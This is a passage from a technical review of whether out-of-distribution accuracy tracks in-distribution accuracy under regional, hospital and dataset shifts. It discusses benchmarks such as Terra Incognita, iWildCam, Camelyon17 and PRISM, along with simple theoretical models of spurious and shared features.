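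However, FMoW-WILDS is a weak test of what happens in a new region. Its training and OOD images come from the same regions across the world. The training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. Region matters only in the scoring, which uses each model's accuracy in its worst region. A developer who trains a model on images from Europe and then uses it in Africa can't use the rising line on FMoW-WILDS to predict what will happen.

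iWildCam-WILDS is a closer match to Terra Incognita. Its photographs come from camera traps around the world, the task is to identify the species of animal, if there is one, and all the OOD photographs come from cameras that are absent from the training set. The rising trend that Miller and colleagues found here was looser, with an R² of 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. For any single model trained from scratch, ID accuracy therefore predicts the OOD result only roughly.

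The pretrained models also follow a different line from the models trained from scratch, which didn't happen on FMoW-WILDS. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that a network pretrained on ImageNet learns to handle objects seen from many viewpoints, which helps with images from an unfamiliar camera. Satellites always look down from above, so this ability would help little there. Miller and colleagues did find that weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, changes the relation between ID and OOD results among the pretrained models. A plot that mixes models with different pretraining and settings could therefore look scattered on iWildCam even if each group follows its own line.

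### Why do the two camera-trap datasets disagree?

Terra Incognita and iWildCam both test a network on photographs from unfamiliar cameras. Wenzel and colleagues saw a clear rise in out-of-distribution accuracy as in-distribution accuracy increased on iWildCam, but no such rise on Terra Incognita.

Pretraining can't explain this, because Wenzel and colleagues used the same nine pretrained architectures and the same fine-tuning settings for both datasets. The choice of metric can't explain it either. They measured plain accuracy on both, and out-of-distribution performance on iWildCam still rises when Miller and colleagues measure it with macro F1.

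A more promising explanation is the number of cameras in the training set. On Terra Incognita, the networks were trained on images from one camera, so they saw one background, one angle and one mix of species. On iWildCam, they were trained on images from many cameras, so a new camera differed less from what they had already seen. The drops in accuracy fit this explanation. On new cameras, the nine architectures lose an average of 53 points on Terra Incognita but only about 2 points on iWildCam, where two of them do slightly better on the new cameras.

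Results from training on three of the Terra Incognita locations and testing on the fourth also fit. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reports that networks with standard training score 51% when tested at location 100, 43% at location 38, 58% at location 43 and 38% at location 46. The average is 47%, compared with 26% to 36% for Wenzel and colleagues' architectures, which had trained on one location. Only part of the improvement may come from the variety of cameras, because three locations also provide more photographs than one and the two studies differ in other ways. The higher average also doesn't show whether better models would now score higher than worse ones at a new location.

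The test sets also differ. Each Terra Incognita plot uses photographs from a single camera, while iWildCam pools photographs from many. Pooling averages out the quirks of individual cameras, such as unusual mixes of species. It can also produce a rising line that some parts of the data don't show, as Salaudeen and colleagues found on standard benchmarks. If each iWildCam camera were plotted separately, some of the plots might therefore be flat or scattered.

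Random variation in training may also hide a trend on Terra Incognita. *SWAD* (2021), again using three training locations, reports that standard training reaches 49.8% ± 4.4 accuracy at location 100 and 56.9% ± 1.8 at location 43. Wenzel and colleagues trained each configuration only once. If their results varied as much, a slight upward trend could easily have looked like no trend.

A table of OOD results can easily suggest flatness. In the same comparison, the 13 methods all score between 54.9% and 57.4% at location 43, while at location 100 they range from 41.2% to 54.6%. The narrow range at location 43 could be a case of no transfer, or the methods may have had nearly the same ID accuracy, in which case we shouldn't expect their OOD accuracies to differ much.

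### Do newer models still stay flat on Terra Incognita?

The networks in Wenzel and colleagues' study are several years old, and accuracy on Terra Incognita has since risen a good deal. *HyperAI's Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, a compiled leaderboard, lists an average OOD accuracy of 69.6% for its best entry, which uses the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B. Several entries based on RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network, score between 61% and 65%. An entry that fine-tunes CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, scores 61.9%.

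These results rule out the explanation that something about the new locations keeps every network at around 30%, but they don't rule out the flat pattern itself. The usual practice on this benchmark, which OoD-Bench also follows, is to train on every location except the test location, so these scores should be compared with the 47% from three training locations. Many entries also combine a new network with a new training method, so it is hard to tell which one produced a gain.

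The leaderboard gives no ID accuracies either. If the newer networks also score much higher at their training locations, a plot that included them would show a rising line from the older networks to the newer ones. If their ID accuracy is about the same as that of the older networks, the plot would look more like the vertical pattern. In both cases, the OOD accuracy of the whole group would no longer be constant. Networks with the same pretraining could still form a flat row within the group, but checking this would require a plot with both accuracies for each training location.

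### US states and other regions

Regional shifts are also common in tabular data, where each example is a row of recorded facts, such as a person's age, education and working hours. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 22 learning algorithms, each with 200 settings, on census and traffic data. They trained models on data from one state or city and tested them on data from another. For comparison, they also included a shift in time and an artificial shift in age.

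They also split each drop in accuracy into two parts. One part comes from a change in the mix of inputs, such as more older workers in the new region. The other comes from a change in the relation between the inputs and the label, for example when people with the same age, education and job earn less in the new region.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share of the drop from a changed relation | R² |
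|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% | 0.50 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
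| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

All six changes of place have a lower R² than the changes in time and age. Again, the size of the drop in accuracy doesn't explain this. Accuracy falls by about as much from younger to older Californians as from California to Puerto Rico, but R² is 0.84 for the change in age and 0.19 for the change in place.

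Liu and colleagues attribute the poor fits to changes in the relation between inputs and label. The table supports this as a broad contrast between the regional shifts and the other two. Among the regional shifts, however, a larger share from a changed relation does not go with a poorer fit. Taxi trips have the largest share and the highest R², while traffic accidents have the smallest share and an R² close to zero.

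We can't tell from R² whether any of these regional shifts are flat, and Liu and colleagues give no slopes. Their description suggests scatter, because they report that accuracy in the new region varies considerably and that the ranking of the algorithms changes from one shift to another. Under a flat pattern, all the algorithms would do about equally well in the new region, with no meaningful ranking among them.

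A regional shift can leave considerable room for improvement. In one experiment, they added a census variable on people's ability to speak English to the income task and retrained a model based on decision trees. Its accuracy in California hardly changed, from 81.7% to 81.8%, but its accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%. On a scatter plot with California accuracy on the horizontal axis and Puerto Rico accuracy on the vertical axis, the model would move almost straight up. Tuning the original models on Californian data could not have produced the same gain in the same way, because they had no access to this variable.

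The way the cases were selected limits how far these results generalize to other regions. Liu and colleagues chose their examples from pairs of places where accuracy fell substantially. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) limits its 15 tasks to datasets on which strong, well-tuned models show a statistically significant gap between ID and OOD accuracy. Both collections therefore probably under-represent pairs of similar states, where a model trained in one state loses little accuracy in the other.

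Anyone looking for flat lines between states also has to work out the chance level for each state separately. *Context matters for fairness* (2022) lists the ratio of higher to lower incomes by state in a census task. A model that always predicts the lower income would be right for 50% of people in Connecticut, 56% in California and 72% in Arkansas. Models that all scored 72% would therefore have learned nothing useful about Arkansas, but in Connecticut the same score would be 22 points above chance.

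How the data is represented can also affect a comparison between states. The income models of Mattioli and colleagues that gave everybody the same answer were trained on census rows that had been rewritten as text and then turned into lists of numbers by language models. Models trained with the same settings on the original table didn't fail this way. If a group of models gave everybody the same answer only in the new state, their accuracy would equal the share of people there for whom that answer is correct, whatever their ID accuracy. The flat line could then come from how the data is represented rather than from the distance between the two states.

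## Does a change of hospital produce the pattern?

In published results on tissue slides, a change of hospital mostly produces scatter. Some models do as well at the new hospital as at the old ones, while others with the same ID accuracy do no better than guessing. One recent benchmark includes a result where OOD accuracy stays flat at chance level, but the diagnosis changed along with the hospital. These results don't cover X-rays or patient records, where a new hospital may bring quite different changes.

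### Camelyon17-WILDS

Camelyon17-WILDS consists of 96 × 96 pixel patches from digital scans of lymph nodes, taken from patients with breast cancer. The task is to decide whether the central 32 × 32 square of a patch contains any tumour tissue. The training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The ID test set has another 33,560 patches from the same 30 slides. The OOD test set comes from ten slides at a different hospital. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to differences in how laboratories stain and scan tissue.

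Wenzel and colleagues suggest that the shift also involves the labels. This can't be a change in the share of tumour patches, though, because Miller and colleagues report that all three sets are balanced between the two classes. The balance also means that chance accuracy is 50%.

The ID test patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so a model can score well partly by learning what those particular slides look like. High ID accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model would be accurate on a new slide, even one from the same hospital.

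Miller and colleagues trained 461 models on this dataset. When they plotted neural networks and simpler models trained from scratch, the models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. OOD accuracy also varied widely at other levels of ID accuracy, so the plot looks like a cloud with a weak upward trend (R² = 0.40). Wenzel and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained networks on the same split, classified the result as a vertical line. The two descriptions are compatible, since a cloud looks like a vertical line if all the models have nearly the same ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues found falling lines on Camelyon17 among classifiers that they had retrained.

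This is not "no transfer", although ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly in both cases. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, the best would misclassify about 50 of 1,000 patches from the fourth hospital, and the worst about 500. If nothing transferred, all of these models would misclassify about 500, so the best ones must have learned something from the three training hospitals that also holds at the fourth.

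Even the models at 50% accuracy may have learned something useful. A new stain could push nearly all their scores past the cut-off while tumour patches still score higher than normal ones, as with the scanner that darkened every image.

### Is the scatter just luck in training?

Two training runs of the same network can end in different solutions, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged its accuracies to see how much of the scatter comes from this randomness.

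An R² of 0.40 means that ID accuracy accounts for 40% of the variance in OOD accuracy. If the other 60% came only from independent luck in each run, averaging ten runs would cut it to 6% of the original variance, and R² would rise to roughly 0.40 / 0.46, or 0.87. The table compares this prediction with the R² that Miller and colleagues found for three ways of training.

| Training | R², single runs | Predicted R² if all scatter were luck | R², averages of ten runs |
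|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| With colour jitter | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

For models trained from scratch, averaging made no difference, so most of the scatter must come from lasting differences between the models, such as their architecture. But *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a paper on underspecification, notes that in earlier tests OOD accuracy on this dataset varied widely when only the random seed changed, so chance also plays a part.

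Colour jitter, which here randomly varies the colours of the training patches to imitate the differences between hospitals, changes this result. It raised the average OOD accuracy and narrowed the scatter. Averaging ten runs then brought R² close to the predicted value, so most of the remaining scatter was probably luck. Miller and colleagues caution that all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so the tight trend may not hold for weaker ones.

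R² also depends on when training stops. The averages for models trained from scratch come from networks trained to convergence. When Miller and colleagues stopped each network at its best point on ID validation data, R² rose from 0.39 to 0.77. Stopping at the best point on data from another unfamiliar hospital raised it only to 0.46. They did not determine why.

The R² of 0.05 for pretrained networks reflects scatter, since Miller and colleagues describe the variability among these networks as still extremely high. This is the number readers are most likely to mistake for evidence that out-of-distribution accuracy stays flat.

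### Ten slides from one hospital

The OOD test set has 85,054 patches, which is more than enough to measure a model's accuracy on these ten slides. *Predicting is not Understanding* reports a few experiments in which models' accuracy on a held-out 1% of the OOD test set, fewer than 1,000 patches, had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test set. The differences between models are therefore not due to which patches ended up in the test set.

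Other slides from the same hospital could still give different results. If a model's successes on patches from the same slide have a correlation of 0.1, then by the formula for grouped images given earlier, the 85,054 patches count as only about 100 independent ones, and the standard error is 4 to 5 points for accuracies between 50% and 75%. This is too small to explain a range of 45 points, but it makes differences of a few points unreliable. The uncertainty may be larger for tumour patches, which are concentrated in two or three of each hospital's roughly ten slides, according to *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026), a benchmark of models for analysing tissue slides.

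A model's accuracy at one new hospital is also a poor guide to its accuracy at another. *Predicting is not Understanding* compared models on both of the OOD sets that come with Camelyon17-WILDS. ID accuracy did not correlate with accuracy on either set, but the models made different trade-offs between the two sets, which would not happen if OOD accuracy were flat across models.

### Pretrained networks that all pass 90%

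Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, got much more uniform results on Camelyon17. They studied 100 pretrained networks with 3 million to 600 million parameters. After fine-tuning, all their models exceeded 90% accuracy at the new hospital.

This could be a flat line near the ceiling. Naganuma and colleagues say the high scores make the models hard to tell apart, but they still see a general trend for larger models to do better. Such a trend can matter even between 90% and 100%, because a model with 99% accuracy makes a tenth as many errors as one with 90%.

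We would also need the ID accuracies to call the row flat. For Camelyon17, Naganuma and colleagues plot OOD accuracy against the number of parameters and against ImageNet accuracy, but not against ID accuracy. The points could also form a rising line or a short vertical one on that plot.

It is less clear why these networks all did well when the results of Miller and colleagues' pretrained networks varied so widely. Naganuma and colleagues tested on one hospital and used the other four for training and validation, whereas Miller and colleagues trained on three. An extra hospital adds variety to the training data, and the test hospital may also have been easier.

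How the training settings were chosen is another possible reason. Naganuma and colleagues tried several settings for each network and kept the one with the highest ID validation accuracy. This resembles the early stopping that raised R² to 0.77 for Miller and colleagues, and both procedures may exclude runs that went badly wrong. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

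### When the diagnosis changes too

PRISM tests eight foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. Seven were pretrained on pathology images, and the eighth, CLIP, on general images with captions. Koyun used the networks, without changing them, to turn each image into a list of numbers. Koyun then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from those numbers.

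The original version of the OOD test used four datasets in two pairs. Koyun trained on each dataset and tested on its partner.

| Dataset | Tissue | What counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| PCam | Lymph node | Tumour |
| MHIST | Colorectal polyps | Sessile serrated adenoma, as opposed to hyperplastic polyp |
| CRC | Colorectal tissue | Tumour |
| BRACS | Breast | Invasive carcinoma or ductal carcinoma in situ |

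Koyun describes transfer between these datasets as near chance for every model. The averages support this. Across the eight models, the mean AUC is 0.55 from PCam to MHIST, 0.58 from MHIST to PCam, 0.56 from CRC to BRACS and 0.51 from BRACS to CRC, where 0.5 is chance. The individual results, sorted here by the last column, vary much more:

| Model | PCam → MHIST | MHIST → PCam | CRC → BRACS | BRACS → CRC |
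|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.585 | 0.685 | 0.635 | 0.746 |
| Midnight | 0.445 | 0.430 | 0.454 | 0.622 |
| GigaPath | 0.588 | 0.487 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| CLIP | 0.484 | 0.628 | 0.661 | 0.527 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.645 | 0.561 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| PLIP | 0.548 | 0.575 | 0.613 | 0.434 |
| UNI | 0.442 | 0.589 | 0.523 | 0.401 |
| CONCH | 0.633 | 0.696 | 0.428 | 0.240 |

From BRACS to CRC, the models' AUCs range from 0.240 to 0.746. CONCH's 0.240 is well below chance, so it usually ranks the images in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.760, higher than any other model's in the column, so some signal did carry over from BRACS to CRC, but in the wrong direction.

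The transfer from MHIST to PCam is the best test for a flat line across models, because AUCs on the training source vary most there, from 0.738 to 0.916. A line fitted to the eight models has a slope of 0.97, with a 90% interval from −0.11 to 2.05, and the models lie about 8 AUC points from it. Eight models are too few to determine the slope precisely, and the spread is too large for a flat pattern. Much of the slope also depends on Midnight, which has the lowest AUC on both datasets.

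The flat pattern does appear when the same model gets more training data. Several models trained on MHIST and tested on PCam stayed at an AUC of 0.4 to 0.5, whether they trained on 18 labelled images or 1,849. With more labels, GigaPath's AUC on MHIST rose from 0.670 to 0.887, but its AUC on PCam was still only 0.487 with the largest training set. This is close to "no transfer" in the literal sense, since getting better at classifying polyps did not help the model find tumours in lymph nodes.

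The extra labels even made the models' confidence less trustworthy. Koyun measured this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of a positive label and how often the label is positive. On PCam, GigaPath's calibration error rose from 0.243 with the fewest MHIST labels to 0.462 with the most.

Using accuracy could have made some of these results look flatter than they were. In 57% of the cases in the original transfer test, the classifier assigned more than 99% of the images to one class, like the income models that gave everybody the same answer. The same thing happened within MHIST when the classifiers were trained on only 18 images. All eight models had a macro F1 of 0.387, the score for a constant answer with about 63% accuracy, but their AUCs ranged from 0.499 to 0.704.

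### Twenty pairs of hospitals with the same labels

Koyun then repeated the test with the five hospitals in Camelyon17, where the tissue and the definition of a tumour stay the same. Each classifier was trained on patches from one hospital and tested on each of the other four, which gives 20 pairs of training and test hospitals. With all the training labels, the models' average AUC at the new hospitals ranged from 0.885 for CLIP to 0.996 for Virchow2.

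These scores are close to the maximum of 1, but they aren't flat. Averaged over all amounts of training data, the AUC is 0.966 for PLIP and 0.995 for Virchow2. PLIP therefore ranks a normal patch above a tumour patch about 3.4% of the time, and Virchow2 about 0.5% of the time.

The models also seem to rank similarly at the old and new hospitals. Koyun compares each ranking with a composite score using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, but doesn't report the correlation between the ID and OOD rankings. Eight models form 28 pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.71 for ID AUC means that 4 pairs are ordered differently than in the composite ranking, and a τ of 0.93 for OOD AUC means that 1 is. The ID and OOD rankings can then disagree on at most 5 pairs. The ID scores are somewhat inflated, because patches from the same slide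 appear in the training set and the ID test set.

AUC depended little on which hospitals were used for training and testing. Averaged over the models, the standard deviation was 0.008 between training hospitals and 0.008 between test hospitals, much less than the gap between CLIP and Virchow2. A change of hospital can still be a problem for a model with unsuitable features. CLIP's AUC was below 0.85 on 8 of the 20 hospital pairs, while no other model fell below that level on any pair.

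These results don't contradict the 50% accuracies that Miller and colleagues found, since AUC stays the same when a new stain shifts all the scores equally, even if accuracy falls. The models also differ, since most of Koyun's were pretrained on a great many pathology slides.

### How much do the labels explain?

The 20 hospital pairs show that differences in staining, scanners and patients between these five hospitals are not enough to bring good pathology models down to chance. Something else must explain the failures on the original pairs, and the changed definition of a positive label is an obvious candidate.

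The difference in task is a convincing explanation for the lack of transfer between PCam and MHIST. Telling two kinds of colorectal polyp apart (MHIST) is a different task from finding tumour tissue in a lymph node (PCam), so there is no reason to expect a classifier for one to work for the other. Koyun makes the same point, noting that this is not OOD generalisation in the standard sense.

The explanation is weaker for CRC and BRACS. Cancer counts as positive in both datasets, even if the exact categories differ, yet the average AUC is only 0.56 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. The tissue also changes from colon to breast, which may matter as much as the labels. Koyun acknowledges that tissue, site and label definition all change together in the original pairs. The hospital pairs keep the tissue and labels fixed, so comparing the two sets of results can't separate the effect of tissue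 from the effect of labels.

A cleaner experiment would change the labels and the organ separately. Researchers could test a classifier on the same slides labeled under two definitions of cancer, then keep one definition and change only the organ. If AUC fell to chance in the first test but not in the second, the labels would be the main cause.

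## Why would a better model gain nothing on new data?

A better model gains nothing on new data when it makes as many new errors there as it corrects. Suppose two models score 80% and 95% on the training source. The better model might be the only one right on 17% of the images, and the weaker model the only one right on 2%, which makes a lead of 15 points. On the new source, the lead disappears if these two shares are equal. Both may be zero because the models succeed and fail on the same images, or both may be 20% because the models are guessing on most of them.

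The same accounting shows when a better model should keep its lead. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) look for conditions under which accuracies fall near a rising line. Teney and colleagues summarise their answer as two conditions: the same data points are about equally likely in both sources, and a better model seldom fails where a weaker one succeeds. If both hold, most of the 17% carries over and few cases where only the weaker model succeeds offset it, so the line can be flat only if at least one condition fails.

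### What the distance bound allows

The classical bound introduced earlier limits the gap between a model's two accuracies to *d*, the distance between the distributions. *d* can be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

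Suppose five models score between 60% and 95% on the training source and about 10% on the new one. The best model loses 85 points, so the distance between the two sources must be at least 0.85. At a distance of exactly 0.85, the bound allows the best model any OOD accuracy from 10% to 100%, and the weakest model any from 0% to 100%.

The total variation distance also counts differences that are irrelevant to the task. If two cameras have different backgrounds, the distributions of their photographs may hardly overlap, which puts the distance near 1 even if the animals look the same. On iWildCam, networks lost only about 2 points of accuracy on photographs from new cameras.

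Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a more useful condition for sparse classifiers, which depend on few features. They prove that such a classifier generalizes to new data if the training and new distributions overlap enough on the features that determine the label and on those the classifier uses. The distributions can differ arbitrarily on all other features. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that relies on a feature specific to the training source, however accurate the model is there.

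### A class signal that fades

Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which the slope of the line can be calculated. There are two equally common classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. The inputs of one class scatter around a mean **μ** and those of the other around −**μ**, with standard deviation σ in every direction. In the new source, the mean and the noise become

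**μ**′ = α**μ** + β**Δ** and σ′ = γσ,

where **Δ** is a random direction of length 1. The factor α weakens or strengthens the class signal that was present in training, β adds a new signal in a random direction, and γ scales the noise.

A linear classifier with weights **θ** predicts the sign of **θ**ᵀ*x*. Its accuracy on the training source is Φ(**θ**ᵀ**μ** / σ‖**θ**‖). Substituting the new mean and noise gives

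Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × **θ**ᵀ**Δ**/‖**θ**‖.

The last term is usually tiny when *d* is large, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. Miller and colleagues prove that if the classifier is independent of **Δ**, the term's size is at most (β/γσ)√(2 log(2/δ)/*d*) with probability at least 1 − δ. On the probit scale, the models then lie close to a straight line with slope α/γ through the point where both accuracies are 50%.

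The line becomes flat when the signal shrinks sharply relative to the noise. The table shows the OOD accuracy the formula gives when the last term is negligible.

| Slope α/γ | ID 60% | ID 80% | ID 95% | ID 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 66.3% | 79.5% | 87.8% |
| 0.2 | 52.0% | 56.7% | 62.9% | 67.9% |
| 0.05 | 50.5% | 51.7% | 53.3% | 54.6% |

With a slope of 0.05, raising ID accuracy from 80% to 95% raises accuracy on the new source by only 1.6 points. On a test set of 2,000 independent images, the standard error of a single accuracy near 50% is 1.1 points, so the trend would be hard to see. A slope this small is an extreme case because the signal must become 20 times weaker relative to the noise. Miller and colleagues simulated a much milder shift, with a slope of 0.7 and 100,000 dimensions. Their linear classifiers followed the predicted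 line, and so did nearest-neighbour models, which the theorem does not cover.

When the signal is weak, the number of dimensions helps determine whether the points form a flat row or a cloud. If β/γσ is 1, the 95% bound on the last term is 0.009 probit units with 100,000 dimensions and 0.27 with 100. Near chance, 0.27 units is about 11 percentage points in either direction, so classifiers with different weights could vary widely in OOD accuracy even though ID accuracy still had almost no effect on it.

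The new data may still be classifiable when a row is flat at chance. If α is close to zero and β/γσ is 2, a classifier whose weights point along **Δ** is right 97.7% of the time. Nothing in the training source reveals this direction, so training better on that source doesn't help. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data may contain information about **Δ**, in which case pretrained models could lie above the line.

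This model can explain flat accuracy only at chance level, because every line in it passes through 50%. It can't explain why a group of classifiers would all score 60% on two balanced classes.

### Shared and source-only features

OOD accuracy can easily stay flat above chance if some features work in both sources and others work only in the training source. Suppose every model recognises 20% of the new cases from shared features and guesses between two classes on the rest. Half the guesses are right, so OOD accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, for all of them.

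On the training source, the models can also use source-only features, such as a scanner artefact that happens to accompany one diagnosis. Let *s* be the share of cases that a model recognises from shared features, and *u* the share of the remaining cases that it gets right from source-only features. If it guesses on whatever is left, then

ID accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 + *u*)/2

OOD accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2.

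The second formula does not contain *u*, so better use of source-only features can raise ID accuracy from 60% to 100% without changing OOD accuracy.

The same set-up produces other patterns when the improvement comes from somewhere else. Each model in the next table starts from one that scores 60% on both sources. The last row assumes that source-only features point to the wrong class in the new source.

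| What the better models improve | OOD at 60% ID | OOD at 80% ID | OOD at 95% ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of source-only features, which are useless in the new source | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Use of shared features | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Use of source-only features, which are reversed in the new source | 60% | 40% | 25% |

The vertical pattern appears when source-only features are already enough to classify nearly all training examples. With *u* fixed at 0.95, increasing *s* from 0.2 to 0.8 raises ID accuracy only from 98% to 99.5%, but raises OOD accuracy from 60% to 90%. If *s* and *u* vary independently from model to model, the plotted accuracies form a cloud.

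The level at which out-of-distribution accuracy stays flat depends on the number of classes as well as on the shared features. A model that recognises 20% of cases and guesses on the rest gets 60% accuracy with two equally common classes, but 28% with ten.

Terra Incognita could be a case of this kind. A network trained on images from one camera may learn how a species typically looks from that height and angle, which would help little elsewhere, while general knowledge of animal shapes from pretraining would help at every camera. This is consistent with an OOD accuracy that is low but perhaps above chance. However, Wenzel and colleagues did not measure which image features their networks relied on, so the explanation is a conjecture.

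In some tasks, the shared features are too weak to predict every label, so any additional clue raises ID accuracy and training improves the source-only features too. But *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that models rely on unreliable clues even when the shared features are sufficient. In its standard example of telling cows from camels, most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The shape of the animal is enough to identify it, yet models still use the background.

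One experiment tested this on images of handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Each image was turned into enough numerical features for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly, then given one more number that imitated a background colour. In training, this number agreed with the label in anywhere from half to all cases. In the new source, it always disagreed. A classifier that separated the training classes by the widest possible margin had lower OOD accuracy the more reliable the colour had been in training.

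This is surprising, because the widest-margin classifier should rely on the shape. The simplest version of the task has only four kinds of example, one for each combination of shape and background. They form the corners of a rectangle, and the widest-margin classifier ignores the background completely. On richer data, classifiers do use the background, and Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two imbalances that the correlation creates in the training set, one geometric and one statistical. They also prove that, in tasks this easy, the linear models they study don't use the background if both imbalances are absent.

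The link between colour and label reverses in the digit experiment, so the experiment is closer to the last row of the table than to the first. It shows why models pick up source-only features, but whether OOD accuracy stays flat or falls depends on what happens to those features in the new source.

### A feature that becomes noisier

A feature doesn't have to reverse to do harm. Teney and colleagues show this with linear regression, where the model predicts a number *y* and the loss is the mean squared error. Their invariant features determine *y* in the same way in both sources, apart from some noise. Each spurious feature has the form

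*x* = *y* + α × noise,

where α differs between the two sources. Their Theorem 1 states that giving the model one more spurious feature lowers its ID loss and, if α changes enough, raises its OOD loss. In the ID line of the theorem as printed, the right-hand side subtracts the two losses in the wrong order, which would make the difference positive. The proof in their appendix gives the correct sign: ID loss falls, because the model has more information to fit the training source with.

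A single feature is enough to check both signs. Let *y* and the noise each have mean 0 and variance 1, and write *a* for α in the training source and *b* for α in the new one. Without the feature, the best prediction is always 0, and the loss is 1 in both sources. With it, regression on the training source gives the feature a weight of 1/(1 + *a*²), and the losses become

ID loss = *a*²/(1 + *a*²)

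OOD loss = (*a*⁴ + *b*²)/(1 + *a*²)².

ID loss is always below 1, so the feature helps on the training source. OOD loss is below 1 if the noise variance in the new source, *b*², is less than 1 + 2*a*², and above 1 if it is greater. With *a* = 1, the feature halves ID loss from 1 to 0.5. OOD loss is also 0.5 when *b*² is 1, but it rises to 1 when *b*² is 3 and to 2 when *b*² is 7.

At a variance of exactly 3, the better model gains nothing on new data. Teney and colleagues don't discuss this boundary, but it follows from their model. The line is flat only at this variance, and only for the two models compared. A model that gives the feature a weight of 0.25, half the regression weight, has an ID loss of 0.625 and an OOD loss of 0.75. As the weight grows from 0 to 0.5, ID loss falls steadily, while OOD loss first falls and then rises back to its starting value.

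Someone who looked only at the slope of a fitted line could easily mistake such a hump for a flat row. Teney and colleagues found a similar pattern on Camelyon17, where OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

A feature that carries no information in the new source affects squared error differently from accuracy. In the two-class example, it led to random guesses, which left accuracy at 60%. In a regression, it adds noise to every prediction, so the loss goes up. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses this case, with a new source in which the true and spurious features are independent. The more a regression learned the spurious correlation, the lower its ID loss could be, but the higher the theoretical minimum of its OOD loss. Experiments with photographs of boats and trucks supported the ID half of this result. Accuracy can therefore stay flat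 while predictions get worse by other measures.

### Does a more severe shift make the line flatter?

Teney and colleagues order the patterns by the size of the shift, from a rising line under a mild shift to a horizontal one under a severe shift. They base this order on the idea that a larger shift makes more features spurious. As more features become unreliable, the training data no longer determine which ones a model should use. Under an extreme shift, nearly every useful feature is spurious, and hardly any model learns something relevant.

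The simplest test of this ordering uses the loss of accuracy as a measure of severity. The next table shows this loss for DeiT, the network with the lowest average error in Wenzel and colleagues' study. The relative loss is the drop in accuracy divided by ID accuracy.

| Task | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Relative loss | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 72.5% | 71.1% | 2% | Rising |
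| Camelyon17 | 97.8% | 84.4% | 14% | Vertical |
| FMoW | 53.2% | 45.7% | 14% | Rising |
| RxRx1 | 7.5% | 6.1% | 19% | Rising |
| SVIRO | 98.6% | 78.1% | 21% | Almost always vertical |
| VLCS | 88.2% | 67.2% | 24% | Rising or vertical |
| Office-Home | 86.9% | 65.9% | 24% | Rising |
| PACS | 96.7% | 66.7% | 31% | Rising or vertical |
| DomainNet | 68.4% | 29.7% | 57% | Rising |
| Terra Incognita | 87.3% | 33.9% | 61% | Horizontal or cloud |

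The ordering is right at both ends but not in between. The relative loss on DomainNet is four times that on Camelyon17, yet DomainNet has the rising line. SVIRO and Office-Home have similar losses but different patterns. This agrees with Wenzel and colleagues' finding on task difficulty.

ID accuracy separates some of these tasks better than the loss does. The two tasks whose pattern is mostly or wholly vertical have ID accuracies near 98%, which leaves models little room to differ. Four of the five tasks with a consistently rising line have ID accuracies below 75%. Ten tasks are too few to establish a rule, but a vertical line may partly reflect how easy the training source is.

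Teney and colleagues could fairly reply that severity means the number of features that become spurious, which a drop in accuracy measures badly. But nobody can test the ordering without a way to count these features that doesn't rely on the pattern. Teney and colleagues suggest developing such a measure along the axes of diversity shift and correlation shift, but these don't separate Terra Incognita from the rising tasks, as noted earlier.

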